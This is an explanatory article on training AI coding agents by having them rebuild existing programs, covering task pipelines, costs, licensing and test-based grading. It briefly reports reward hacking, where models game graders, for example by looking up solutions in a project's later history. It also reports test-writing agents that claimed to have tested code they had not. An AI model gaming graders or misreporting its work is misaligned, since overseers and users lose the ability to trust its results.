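# Training AI agents by having them rebuild existing software

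## The proposal to rebuild existing software as training

Replication training is a way of teaching AI agents to program by having them rebuild existing software. An automatic grader scores each copy by comparing its behaviour with the original's. An agent is a language model that runs commands on a computer, reads the output and edits files until it declares the job finished. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) named the method in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* and predicted that it would become the next stage of AI training. Later papers also call it "program reproduction" or "source-free program synthesis". It is meant to relieve a shortage of training tasks that results from the way agents learn.

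### How an agent learns from graded tasks

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, define the *environment* as the actions open to the model and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. For programming, that usually means a sealed-off computer with files and tools. They define a *task* as a prompt that states a goal, plus a grader that determines how far the model reached it. Many people use "environment" to cover both. Besiroglu told the New York Times, as quoted by The Decoder, that building one is like making "a very boring video game".

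In a round of training, the model attempts the same task repeatedly, from a few times to hundreds, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Each attempt produces a *trajectory*, the full record of the model's reasoning, the commands it ran and their results. The grader scores every attempt, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the model more likely to do what it did in the higher-scoring attempts.

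Common versions of the algorithm learn from the difference between attempts. If 2 of 64 attempts at a task succeed, the algorithm can push the model towards those 2 and away from the other 62. If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, there is no difference to learn from and the computation is wasted. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time. Tasks therefore become less useful as models improve, and somebody has to keep supplying harder ones.

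*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) involves no exploration. Trainers take finished trajectories, often from a stronger model (the teacher), and train the weaker model to imitate them step by step. The model can learn something from a single good trajectory, so SFT is practical where a reliable grader is hard to get. Its weakness, as *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* points out, is that a recorded trajectory shows only one path through the task, not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

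The 2025 proposal concerned RL, but *MindForge* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea through SFT. Chen and colleagues collected 1,001 trajectories from a teacher model, GLM-5.2, averaging 182 turns and about 177,000 tokens (word fragments) each. Almost all show the teacher exploring what the original program does, and 59 percent show it tracking down a bug. They kept a trajectory if the teacher finished normally and its code compiled, whether or not the copy behaved correctly. The automatic grade central to the 2025 proposal therefore played no part in selecting the student model's training data.

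Tasks are scarce because a good one takes skilled labour. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, and in rare cases $20,000 for complex software engineering. The grader needs particular care because a model in training will find ways to get the score without doing the work (*reward hacking*), such as looking up the solution in a project's later history. Removing these loopholes takes many rounds of checking. One founder said the bottleneck is managing experts and controlling the quality of their work, and that finding them is not especially hard.

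### The post of June 2025

GPT-3, the model in the post's title, is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Before it, researchers got the best results by pretraining a model on general text and then fine-tuning it separately for each task. GPT-3 was trained on so much more text that it could learn many tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Barnett and colleagues argued that RL in mid-2025 was still at the earlier stage, because models were trained on narrow tasks and their skills broke down outside them. They expected that larger and more varied training would fix this too, using thousands of diverse environments and, by their rough estimate, 10,000 years of work at human speed.

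The analogy with GPT-3 depends on the fact that nobody wrote its training text for that purpose. Barnett and colleagues estimated that 300 billion tokens of text represent tens of thousands of years of human writing. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1, a prominent reasoning model of early 2025, went through RL on about 600,000 maths problems, which would take six years of continuous effort at five minutes a problem. Writing that many tasks by hand, at the prices that Barber and Denain report, would cost between $120 million and $1.2 billion. A large lab could conceivably pay that, as Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. But a maths problem occupies a person for minutes, and demand is increasingly for tasks that occupy an agent for much longer.

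Pretraining avoided this cost because the text was already on the internet. The internet also has plenty of software, and unlike a book, a program can be run to see what it does with a given input. In principle, an existing program therefore provides both the task of rebuilding it and the correct outputs for checking the result.

A replication task, as the post defines it, consists of a detailed specification and a reference implementation, meaning a working program whose behaviour counts as correct. The agent writes its own version, which either behaves identically to the reference or doesn't. The first targets were simple command-line tools (programs that users run by typing commands) that implement obscure hashing and encryption algorithms. These are a sensible place to start because a simple comparison of outputs is usually enough to catch an error. For a fixed input and key, such an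 algorithm normally has one right output, and a mistake in the code tends to garble all of it.

They wrote that from there the approach can "easily extend" to websites, professional software and games, or to single features of them. They gave no argument that this would be easy, and it looks like the weakest step in the post. A game's behaviour depends on timing, the picture on the screen and what the player does next, so it is far less clear what would count as an identical copy. Most tasks researchers have published since then involve command-line programs and code libraries.

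To show what the training would teach, Barnett and colleagues take an encryption tool of 10,000 lines. An agent that copies it from a detailed specification has to:

- read detailed instructions accurately and understand them in depth;
- carry them out precisely, without errors;
- notice its earlier mistakes and reliably recover from them;
- keep up the quality of its work over a period comparable to a month of human development;
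- persist through obstacles instead of settling for something that looks "good enough".

The authors picked these five skills because AI systems of the time often struggled with them. The grader checks only the finished program, not the skills themselves, but they argue that no agent could get a long program exactly right without having them. This seems plausible for a program of 10,000 lines to the extent that the agent works the program out itself, but an agent that remembers the original's source code could score well with much weaker skills. All five skills also concern faithfully carrying out an aim that someone else has set.

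*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a further limit to the comparison with pretraining. In pretraining, a model can learn from every token, because the actual next word corrects each guess. In RL on machine-checkable tasks, it gets feedback only at the end of an attempt that may run to thousands or millions of tokens. Replication tasks fall at the long end of that range. A grader can report the share of tests that a copy passes, which carries more information than a yes or no, but that is still one number for the entire attempt. Plentiful software would therefore make tasks easier to obtain, but it would not make learning from each task more efficient.

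### The authors' doubts and their business

The body of the post is more cautious than its title. Barnett and colleagues concede that writing effective and comprehensive tests is a "non-trivial task" that takes substantial engineering effort. This qualifies their claim that grading is objective and direct, because the reference program determines the correct output but someone still has to choose which inputs to test.

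They also call the tasks somewhat artificial, since programmers rarely need an exact copy of existing software. The exceptions they list are porting a program to a new platform, rewriting an ageing system, and clean-room reimplementation, in which a team rebuilds a product without looking at its code.

Their largest reservation is about how far the method can go. They ask whether replication training will be the last step before AI can do all human work, and answer "We doubt it." They think it could produce systems that complete very complex software projects from precise design specifications, but suspect that these systems would still lack people's open-ended abilities. Skill at coding doesn't necessarily bring skill at high-level management or at planning outside narrow software domains. They present replication training as a bridge to some later paradigm, much as pretraining was a necessary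 step toward replication training.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) all have a commercial stake. In April 2025 they had launched Mechanize to produce simulated work environments, benchmarks and training data, and the company sells training environments. A forecast that AI developers will need enormous numbers of environments helps such a business, and the post ends with a recruitment notice. This is a reason to put more weight on results from people who don't sell environments, though it doesn't refute the argument. The launch announcement also promised environments for long tasks that "lack clear criteria for success", whereas the criteria for replication tasks are mostly clear.

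Two later posts are in tension with the June proposal. In July, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) wrote in *Sweatshop data is over* that good environments were the bottleneck and that full-time specialists would have to spend months building them. In August, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated the cost of computation in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assumed 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 each time a training run uses the task, or $2,400 over five uses. At that price, a cheap but uninformative task wastes more money on computation than it saves. They predicted that labs would move from procedurally generated tasks to expensive ones that domain experts craft individually.

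Collecting existing programs in bulk sounds more like the approach they were warning against. The positions can be partly reconciled, because a mature program, unlike a randomly generated puzzle, reflects years of human design, and the expert could spend time on the tests instead. But then the grader is no longer free, and the supply of tasks depends on engineering budgets as much as on how much software exists.

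### What the agent gets to see

Researchers have built three versions of the task, which differ in whether the agent sees the original's source code, a written specification, or only a program that it can run. For example, an agent might be asked to rebuild gron, a small tool that is one of the simpler programs among the 200 rebuilding tasks in *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026). Gron flattens JSON, a common text format for nested records, into one line per value so that ordinary search tools can find things in it. A record for a person named Ada becomes lines such as `json.name = "Ada";` and `json.emails[0] = "ada@example.org";`.

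When the agent has **the source code**, its job is translation. For example, it might have to rewrite gron, a Go program, in Rust. The code answers any question about gron's behaviour, so the difficulty is in understanding the code and reproducing its exact effects in a language with different rules. *CRUST-Bench* (2025) sets the task of translating C projects into safe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler rules out many memory errors. *SpeC2Rust* (2026) reports translations of eight open-source C projects that pass the originals' end-to-end test scripts. Its pipeline first turns the C project into specification documents and then generates Rust from those, so translation can overlap with building from a description.

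**With a written specification**, the agent has a document that explains what gron is for, which options it accepts and how each kind of value should appear. The agent has to read it closely, then design and write the program. It can only guess at anything the document leaves out. If the document doesn't specify whether item 10 of a list comes before or after item 2, a competent copy may fail the tests through no fault of the agent. People therefore have to make the document exhaustive.

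*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) covers 104 Python libraries. Annotators wrote specifications averaging about 18,800 tokens from an automatic inventory of every function and class, and Python experts reviewed the results. The original projects' tests are used to grade the agent's work. *Repo0* (2026) notes that these specifications also include the original's architecture and module organisation, which leaves the agent less to design. The June 2025 post, with its "detailed specification", is closest to this version, but this version brings back much of the manual work that the proposal was meant to avoid.

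In *RepoZero*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a partial remedy. Their agent receives four sample tests and a description of the functions that other programs can call in the original software, and must rebuild that software in a different programming language. The copy counts as correct if its outputs match the original's on further inputs that the agent doesn't see.

The agent gets only a runnable copy of gron and its documentation. It cannot read gron's code or look for it online. The documentation describes what gron does in general, and the agent has to learn the rest by running gron on different inputs and recording the outputs. It might try a name with a space in it, an empty list, the number 1.0, a list of eleven items or a file with a missing bracket. Yang, Lieret and colleagues describe the program as a "comprehensive but opaque oracle". An oracle gives the correct output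 for an input, so the agent can learn how gron handles any case it thinks to test. The agent then has to choose a language and design and write its own program.

This version needs no handwritten specification, because the existing program serves as one. The agent also has to find out what the software must do, a skill missing from the list of five. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) build training tasks of this type in *ProgramGym* and value them for requiring that skill. They argue that a full requirements document reduces the job to implementation and leaves no room for discovering requirements or designing an architecture.

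The case for replication training rests on three claims. First, the grader already exists, because the original program will produce the right answer to any input. Second, the tasks are abundant and long, because so much software exists and much of it took people months or years to write. Third, the skill transfers to other kinds of programming, and then to work in which there is no original to copy. Barnett and colleagues themselves hedged the claim about grading, and they expected the method to fall short on the final step, from programming to open-ended work.

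## Turning programs into tasks, and how many this yields

Most published software needs work before it can be used as a training task. Old code often fails to compile on a new machine. Many programs depend on an online service, which an agent in a sealed-off computer can't reach. Others give different output each time they run, so there is no fixed result to compare a copy with. Someone has to get each program running, hide its source code and confirm that it behaves consistently. In 2026 three research groups published pipelines in which AI agents do most of this work. Each pipeline turned public code into hundreds or thousands of tasks, whereas the estimate in the June 2025 proposal implies hundreds of thousands.

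### Choosing and building the programs

For MindForge, Chen and colleagues took 2,235 repositories (projects' stored code) from public lists of recommended command-line tools. An "explorer" agent reads each project's code and documentation, without running the program, and decides whether it can become a task. Users must be able to run the program, and it must do useful work offline and behave in ways a test could check. The agent must cite files as evidence and reject any project for which it can't find evidence on an essential point. A conventional program that the agent can't control then checks that the cited files exist. Of the 2,235 projects, 1,206 (54 percent) passed.

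Chen and colleagues revised the offline rule after testing the explorer on projects whose suitability they already knew. The explorer had wrongly rejected some of them, for instance because their documentation contained web addresses. The final rule depends only on what the program mainly does. A file converter with an optional download feature passes, but a tool that mainly fetches data from a public website fails, even if the website needs no password.

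A second agent, the builder, then compiles the program. It has internet access, up to 300 steps and two hours, and it must put all its work into one script that runs on a fresh copy of the code. The pipeline reruns that script in a clean sandbox. It then runs the same few commands on the builder's program and the rebuilt one, and requires identical output, error messages and exit codes (numbers that indicate whether a program succeeded or failed). This catches builds that worked only because the agent had installed something by hand. It is weaker evidence that the program always behaves consistently, because it tests only a few commands.

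Finally, the pipeline checks whether the compiled program and the other files the solving agent will see contain readable pieces of the original source. This matters most for languages such as Python, where users normally run the source code itself. If the builder can't remove them, the pipeline drops the program. In the end, 1,002 programs in 15 languages remained, 45 percent of the starting list. Chen and colleagues used 562 of them to collect training trajectories, and all but three of those programs are written in Go, Rust, C or C++.

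Yang and colleagues, who built ProgramGym, searched more broadly. They found 41,833 C, C++, Go and Rust projects with at least 200 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Removing duplicates, projects with no stated licence and projects that existing benchmarks use left 35,710. Of these, 30,459 contained the kind of file that normally controls a build, which suggests but doesn't guarantee that a project will compile.

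ProgramGym splits the build into two scripts. The first installs the compiler and libraries, with internet access but without the project's code. The second compiles the code offline. The agent that later rebuilds the program also works offline, so a successful offline build of the original is good evidence that the sandbox contains the tools the agent will need.

Much of the difficulty is finding the right versions of those tools. For example, version 4.0 of CMake, a common build tool, fails on some projects written for much older versions, and some Rust projects rely on experimental features that no longer exist. Yang and colleagues let the agent try up to four times and give it the error log after each failure. In one case, the agent left out a package for OpenEXR, an image format, then read the log, added the package and succeeded on its second attempt. The pipeline also rejects scripts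 that suppress error messages, because a failure hidden at this stage would be harder to trace later.

The two pipelines differ most after the build, when ProgramGym has additional agents write hidden tests for every program. A MindForge environment contains the program and its documentation but no hidden tests. It is suitable for recording a teacher's work, but using it for RL would require adding a grader.

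### What the yield and the cost tell us

ProgramGym ended up with 1,648 environments, or 5.4 percent of its 30,459 candidates. Yang and colleagues explain that many projects can't become tasks because they don't build on Linux, need a graphical display or input devices, or take more than an hour to compile or to prepare for measurement. Processing every candidate was also beyond their budget. They don't say how much of the gap each reason accounts for, so 5.4 percent is a lower bound on the share of candidates that would work.

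MindForge's 45 percent is probably too high for the same pool, because its projects came from lists of command-line tools. A general GitHub search also returns libraries and graphical applications that nobody can run from a command line. The two rates give a rough range of 1,600 to 14,000 tasks when applied to all 30,459 candidates.

Building the 1,648 environments took 136.77 billion tokens, or about 83 million each, and the agents used the great majority of those tokens to write tests. The dollar cost depends on the model. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, it would be $83 per task, compared with the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain report for tasks built by people. The grader that the proposal hoped to get from the original program is therefore not free, but agents can apparently produce one for much less than human experts charge. This comparison does not cover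 the grader's quality.

Most of the programs are also small. Yang and colleagues score each one with the formula

complexity = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + number of dependencies) − 2,

where dependencies are other pieces of software that the program needs in order to run. They call a program easy if it scores below 2, medium from 2 up to 4, and hard from 4 upwards. A program with no dependencies is therefore easy if it has fewer than 10,000 lines, and one with a single dependency is easy below 5,000. By this measure 1,492 of the tasks are easy, 151 are medium and 5 are hard. The 10,000-line encryption tool that the 2025 proposal used as its example would already count as medium, a level that fewer than a tenth of the tasks reach.

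The authors say that this skew is deliberate, because current models almost never succeed at a task far beyond their ability, and such a task adds little to training. They also point out that size is an imperfect guide to difficulty, since a large program may offer its users only a few functions. The skew is reasonable for training today's models, but it means that ProgramGym provides less evidence about the supply of long tasks than its 1,648 environments might suggest.

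### Taking features out of web applications

The 2025 proposal also mentioned replicating single features of a product. *ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) built tasks of this kind from 26 web applications, including budgeting tools, a résumé editor and imitations of well-known office software. The agent receives an application with some functions missing, along with a complete version that it can use only through a browser. It must work out how the missing functions behave and put them back.

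To create these tasks, an agent that can read each application's source code first proposes things a user might want to do, then tries them in the browser. When it finds a route that works, it starts again from a clean state and records a direct version, with each action and what should appear on the page afterwards. The pipeline then replays the recording without a model and discards it if anything fails. The agents proposed 2,800 behaviours and recorded 2,350, of which 1,975 replayed reliably.

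Many behaviours depend on others. In a copy of Trello, which organises work as cards on a board, a user has to register, create a board and add a card before opening the card's details. The pipeline keeps recordings in this order so it can replay the earlier steps before testing a later one.

Next, an agent deletes the code behind one behaviour. In some tasks it removes only the code that makes the buttons and forms work, and in others it removes the buttons and forms too. The pipeline accepts the task only if the application still starts, the earlier steps still succeed and the target behaviour now fails. Another agent rejects superficial changes, such as switching off a setting without deleting the code. Restoring the deleted code must make everything work again, which proves that a solution exists.

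The pipeline then combines deletions to make larger tasks, in which several dependent behaviours are missing. It produced 4,063 tasks, 2,862 with one missing behaviour and 1,201 with several. Kim and colleagues built them as a benchmark, which they were still preparing for public release, and left training on them to future work.

Unlike in rebuilding a whole program, the agent in these tasks can see the rest of the application's source code, which makes the work closer to everyday work on an existing product. The tasks also partly resolve the doubt about the proposal's claim that the method would extend easily to websites, because it does extend, but only after considerable engineering. The pipeline has to reset each application's data before every replay, control the clock that its database, server and pages share, and wait for each page to settle before reading it. The checks cover only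 text, page elements and the results of actions, so an application could still pass with a badly wrong layout.

### Software that the pipelines leave out

The exclusions are similar across the three pipelines, although each draws the line in a slightly different place.

| | MindForge, by Chen and colleagues | ProgramGym, by Yang and colleagues | ProgramDistill, by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
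| Network services | Rejects programs whose main function needs the public internet or login credentials | Discards individual tests that use the network | Uses only self-contained applications |
| Hardware and displays | Rejects programs that need special hardware; accepts interactive programs that run in a text terminal | Rejects programs that need a graphical display or input devices; accepts terminal programs | Covers applications in a browser, but no desktop or mobile software |
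| Unstable output | Notes the risk at screening; rebuilds the program if the comparison fails | Discards tests that give different results on two runs or depend on the time | Controls the clock and discards behaviours that don't replay |

ProgramGym can keep a program whose output is partly unstable by testing only the stable part. This keeps more tasks in the collection, but the agent gets no credit for reproducing the rest of the program's output. For example, the tests for a monitoring tool might cover its help text and settings but not the live readings that people use it for.

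The programs that remain mostly take input, produce output and depend on little else. Programs that coordinate several machines, control devices or exchange data with outside services are much harder to include. Much professional software work involves such programs, so even a large collection of replication tasks could cover only a narrow part of programming.

All three pipelines need the original program's source code, even where the solving agent never sees it. MindForge and ProgramGym compile it, and ProgramGym also uses it to measure how much of the program the tests cover. ProgramDistill deletes parts of it. This requirement rules out most commercial software, including much of the professional software and many of the games that the 2025 proposal named as later targets. Someone could still write a task for a closed program by running it and recording its output, but would find it much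 harder to tell which functions the tests missed.

### Licences

Open-source code comes with conditions too. A *copyleft* licence lets anyone use, change and distribute a program, provided that they distribute any derived work under the same terms (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026, *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*). Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, don't impose that condition.

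The pipelines do little to separate the two kinds. ProgramGym requires a project to state a licence, but Yang and colleagues don't mention restricting which one. MindForge's explorer notes whether the licence allows redistribution, but it isn't allowed to reject a program for that reason alone. Their yields therefore count the programs that agents can package, which may be more than a company could lawfully sell in that form. The licence conditions probably matter more to a company that sells environments, and so distributes the programs inside them, than to a lab that builds environments for its own use.

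The copies also raise a licensing problem. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file is encoded, released a new version under the MIT licence. The library had been under a copyleft licence for twenty years. He presented the new version as a complete rewrite by a coding agent. The library's original author objected that people who had been exposed to the old code were still bound by its licence. In reply, the maintainer cited a software comparison that found at most 1.29 percent similarity between the two versions.

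Moumoula and colleagues found that agents' rewrites can score low on similarity even when the agents have full access to the original source code. They had agents rewrite six copyleft Python projects, and in 54 runs they asked for a new design from the ground up. In 42 of those runs, the result was less than 25 percent similar to the original. The scores also varied a lot by chance. They ran each combination of project and agent three times, and in 7 of the 18 combinations the three results fell on both sides of the 25 percent line.

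The established way to avoid the dispute is the clean-room method, in which one team studies the original and writes a specification, and another team that has never seen the source writes the code. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a court held that a rewrite made this way didn't infringe copyright. A replication task with hidden source code is similar, because during the task the agent learns about the program only from its behaviour and documentation. But the same model does both jobs and may have read the source during pretraining. Moumoula and colleagues take no position on the law and studied only agents that could see the source, so their results don't settle the legal status of copies made without access to it. A trainer who discards each copy after grading it probably runs less legal risk than one who publishes copies or trajectories.

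### How many programs 10,000 years would take

The proposal's best-known number is its estimate that RL will need about 10,000 years of tasks, measured by how long people would take to do them. Barnett and colleagues derived it from a computing budget, starting with DeepSeek-R1:

- At five minutes each, 600,000 maths problems represent 50,000 hours of human work. That is 5.7 years for someone who never stops, which the post rounds to six, or 25 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year.
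- They put the computation in that stage of training at about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Matching what labs then spent on pretraining their leading models would take about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as much.
- A thousand times as much task time is about 6,000 continuous years, or 25,000 working years. The authors call 10,000 the likely order of magnitude, because nobody knows how many attempts per task future training will use or how often it will reuse each task.

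The calculation estimates how much task time would use up a pretraining-sized budget. The post presents tens of thousands of years of experience as a requirement for skills to start to generalise, but gives no evidence connecting that requirement to the budget.

The estimate also assumes that future models will use computation at the same rate as DeepSeek-R1, 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per hour of human task time. That rate rises if the model is larger, writes more during each attempt, or makes more attempts per task. A tenfold rise would cut the requirement from 6,000 years to 600. There is some reason to expect the rate to rise. Erdil and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding that the transcripts of models' attempts were growing about fivefold a year, though part of that growth must come from longer tasks and would not change the rate.

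To convey the scale, Barnett and colleagues compare 10,000 years with the effort behind Windows Server 2008, the game *Grand Theft Auto V* and Red Hat Linux 7.1. They put each at around 10,000 years of "cumulative human effort", without defining the year. People normally count software effort in working years, and 10,000 of those come to 20 million hours, or about 2,300 continuous years. If they mean working years, the training estimate, which is in continuous years, is more than four times as large as each of these projects, and the comparison still holds, but only very roughly.

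Suppose, for illustration, that each program represents 160 hours of work, or about a month for one developer. Ten thousand continuous years is 87.7 million hours, which would require about 550,000 programs. The unrounded 6,000 years would require about 330,000, and 10,000 working years would require 125,000.

On the same generous assumption, ProgramGym's 1,648 environments supply 30 continuous years, or 0.3 percent of the target. If all 30,459 of its candidates became tasks, they would supply about 560 years, still under 6 percent. Most of the programs that Yang and colleagues converted are small, so the real figures are probably lower.

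The pool could grow, since ProgramGym covers only four languages and leaves out every project with fewer than 200 stars. Lowering that threshold would add many more projects, but they would tend to be smaller and less well maintained, and many would repeat what popular tools already do. So although code in general is abundant, it is unproven that long, distinct and testable programs are too. Still, Chen and colleagues got a measurable improvement from 562 programs, so training can help long before anyone reaches 10,000 years.

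### Getting more tasks from each program

Taking several tasks from the same program increases the number of tasks but does little to meet the 10,000-year target, which is measured in hours. Dividing a program into features mainly divides up the hours it already had. ProgramDistill averages 156 tasks per application, but if each of its 4,063 tasks took a developer three hours, the whole collection would supply only 1.4 continuous years.

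Splitting is more useful for controlling difficulty, because a complete application may be far too hard for the model being trained. Kim and colleagues can remove one behaviour or eight from the same application, and agents succeed less often when more behaviours are missing. A trainer could start a weak model on single behaviours and add more as it improves, instead of discarding the application.

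Trainers could also create more tasks by asking for each program in several languages. RepoZero already requires the copy to be in a different language from the original. Using five languages would turn 30,000 candidates into 150,000 tasks, and each version would involve real programming. But the model would have to discover the same behaviour each time. Once it has learned how a tool treats an empty list, it may remember this when it writes the next version. In that respect, the extra versions resemble further passes over the same training data. The 10,000-year estimate already assumes that trainers will reuse their tasks as much as DeepSeek did, so counting every language version as a new task would count some of the same experience twice.

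The pools also contain less obvious near-duplicates. Yang and colleagues exclude direct copies of repositories (forks) and remove entries with the same name, but these steps don't remove independently written tools that do the same job. ProgramDistill's 26 applications include two imitations of Trello and two of Jira, a program for tracking work on projects. These four supply 495 tasks, or 12 percent of the total. There are also 2,862 single-behaviour tasks but only 1,975 behaviours, so hundreds of behaviours must appear more than once, presumably with and without their buttons and forms. Tasks are spread unevenly across the applications, with 372 from the résumé editor and 2 from an expense tracker.

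Two Trello imitations built with different tools could still teach a model to recognise the same function in unfamiliar code, but they add less variety than two unrelated applications would. Kim and colleagues seem to share this concern, because when they chose 300 tasks for comparing models, they rotated among the applications to stop the largest from dominating. The number of distinct programs is therefore probably a better guide to diversity than the number of tasks. One could test this directly by training models on equal numbers of tasks, drawn from either few programs or many, and comparing how well they do on new tasks.

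### Cheap tasks and expensive computation

In August 2025, two months after the proposal, Erdil and colleagues warned that even an unlimited supply of tasks would be of little use if most of them wasted computation. They considered it inefficient to pay much less than $500 per task, and expected that figure to rise about fivefold within a year.

Erdil and colleagues calculated that each task would require $480 of computation every time a training run used it, based on a forecast of how long attempts would become. Costs from 2026 allow a rough check. Kim and colleagues report that an average attempt at one of their feature-repair tasks cost $3.89 with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and $33.99 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the 64 attempts per task that Erdil and colleagues assumed, the totals are about $250 and $2,200. The $480 estimate falls between them and was too low for GPT-6 Astra, the most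 capable model. Rebuilding a whole application costs more, since the agents took around 700 steps instead of 200. These are customer prices, so a lab's own costs may be lower, but the original calculation used customer prices too.

The case for buying better tasks gets stronger as attempts become more expensive, as they do with long replication tasks. Suppose a task costs $2,000 from human experts or $83 from an automated pipeline, the price assumed earlier for ProgramGym. If a lab uses each task in five training runs, and the five runs cost $2,400 in computation, the total is $4,400 for the expert task and about $2,480 for the automated one. The expert task is worth buying if the model learns at least 1.8 times as much from it. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, five runs cost about $10,900, and the expert task has to be only 1.2 times as good.

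Erdil and colleagues' criticism of procedurally generated tasks is weaker as an argument against automation, because they tend to treat a low price as a sign of low quality. A pipeline that uses 83 million tokens on a mature program produces a different kind of task from the ones they criticised, and its agents can keep revising their tests for longer than most experts could.

Reports from the market are inconclusive. The prices that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave are mostly below the few thousand dollars per task that Erdil and colleagues predicted, but the interviewees' emphasis on quality control suggests that buyers care about more than quantity. 550,000 tasks would cost $1.1 billion at $2,000 each and $46 million at $83 each, so anyone who wants training on the scale of the proposal has a strong incentive to automate.

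A lab can also find some bad tasks early by trying every new task four times. Training makes 320 attempts at each task (64 in each of five runs), so these trials would add little more than 1 percent to the computation. They would catch most of the tasks that a model always solves, as well as some broken ones. They wouldn't reveal whether a copy that behaves wrongly can still pass all the tests, and a lab that trained on such a task would spend thousands of dollars reinforcing the wrong behavior.

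## Grading a copy against the original program

The simplest way to grade a copy is to run it and the original on the same inputs and compare their behavior, which software testers call *differential testing*. For a command-line program, the grader compares the printed results, error messages and exit codes. It may also compare any files the programs write. For example, a copy of gron might flatten valid records correctly but report success on a file with a missing bracket, where gron reports an error. The copy would pass the tests on valid records and fail the one on the broken file.

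In ProgramBench and ProgramGym, an agent runs the original program and records its behavior in a short test script, which the grader later runs on the copy. The script often checks only part of the output. In an example from Yang, Lieret and colleagues, a test for the database DuckDB loads a table with two people, selects the names of those with a value above 150, and checks that "Bob" appears in the output and "Alice" doesn't. A copy that printed Bob's name in the wrong format would still pass. Their test for FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, is much stricter. It sends a short recording through the program unaltered and requires every byte to come out the same.

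### The oracle problem

Testers can usually think of inputs more easily than they can work out the correct outputs. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of the field, defines the *oracle problem* as the difficulty of finding a reliable way to judge whether an output is correct. A function that identifies leap years is easy to check, but for most real programs nobody knows the correct outputs in advance. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) describes checking outputs by hand as extremely time-consuming. Compilers, simulators and search engines may have no usable oracle, and *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) notes that people often call such programs "untestable".

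Testers use partial oracles, which can judge some outputs without a full description of correct behaviour. For example, any year that a program reports as a leap year must at least be divisible by 4. Differential testing is another partial oracle. In its usual form, the tester compares two programs that should agree. If they disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong, but the tester can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

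Replication training defines the original program's behaviour as correct. This makes even a compiler testable, since the grader only has to check whether the copy does what the original does. *Intramorphic Testing* (2022) says general test oracles, which determine whether a program's output is correct, are scarce because software keeps changing and typically has no formal specification. A replication task avoids both problems by using one fixed version of the program as the specification. However, where the original is wrong, a copy has to reproduce the error to count as correct.

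### From test results to a score

Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecFirst*, write the pass rate of a copy as

pass rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[copy(aᵢ, sᵢ) = original(aᵢ, sᵢ)]

where N is the number of hidden tests, aᵢ is what the user types after the program's name in test i, and sᵢ is any text fed into the program. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. The pass rate is therefore the number of tests passed divided by the number run.

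Benchmarks then average the pass rates over all tasks, so every program counts equally regardless of how many tests it has. If one copy passes 200 of 400 tests and another passes 100 of 100, the average is 75 percent, although the two copies together pass 60 percent of the tests. This matters in ProgramBench, where each program has between 224 and 14,645 tests.

A stricter measure is the share of tasks that are *resolved*, meaning the copy passes every hidden test. ProgramBench also requires that the attempt not be flagged for cheating. A task is *almost resolved* if the copy passes at least 95 percent of its tests.

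Yang, Lieret and colleagues warn that the pass rate doesn't reliably measure how much of a program works, and that it is only good for comparing models with each other. A single failed test, they note, can point to a fundamental flaw. The pass rate is unreliable partly because the penalty for a mistake depends on how many tests happen to cover it. Chen and colleagues describe two attempts at gomplate, a tool that fills in templates. In one, the agent read a list of the tool's function groups early on but left out six of them, and failed 126 tests as a result. In the other, the agent gave a single function the wrong input and output types, and 25 of the 43 tests for that function failed. With a different set of tests, either mistake could have lowered the pass rate by much more or much less.

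### Why passing every test doesn't prove equivalence

A failed test on a stable output proves that the copy differs from the original, but a passed test shows only that the two agree on that input, in the parts of the output that the test checks. Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible inputs, and a computer checking a billion of them per second would need about 585 years.

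No general procedure can determine whether two programs behave identically by analysing their code. If one existed, it could be used to check whether any program P finishes. We could write a second program that runs P, discards its output and then prints "done". This program behaves identically to one that prints "done" immediately if and only if P finishes, so comparing the two would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing's 1936 work rules out a procedure that can do this for every program.

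The result is about arbitrary programs, and people do prove equivalence in particular cases. But when a grader has to handle thousands of programs automatically, its accuracy depends in practice on how well somebody has chosen the tests.

### How agents choose the inputs

The agents that write ProgramGym's tests can read the original's source code, unlike the agent that later rebuilds the program. The pipeline divides each program into modules, up to four if it rates the program easy and up to eight if it rates it hard, and assigns an agent to each module. It also compiles a version of the program that records which lines run. After each round of test writing, the agent receives a list of files containing code that no test has run. The list starts with partly tested files and covers at most a tenth of the remaining files at a time. Yang and colleagues found that agents given everything at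 once tended to claim they had tested things they hadn't.

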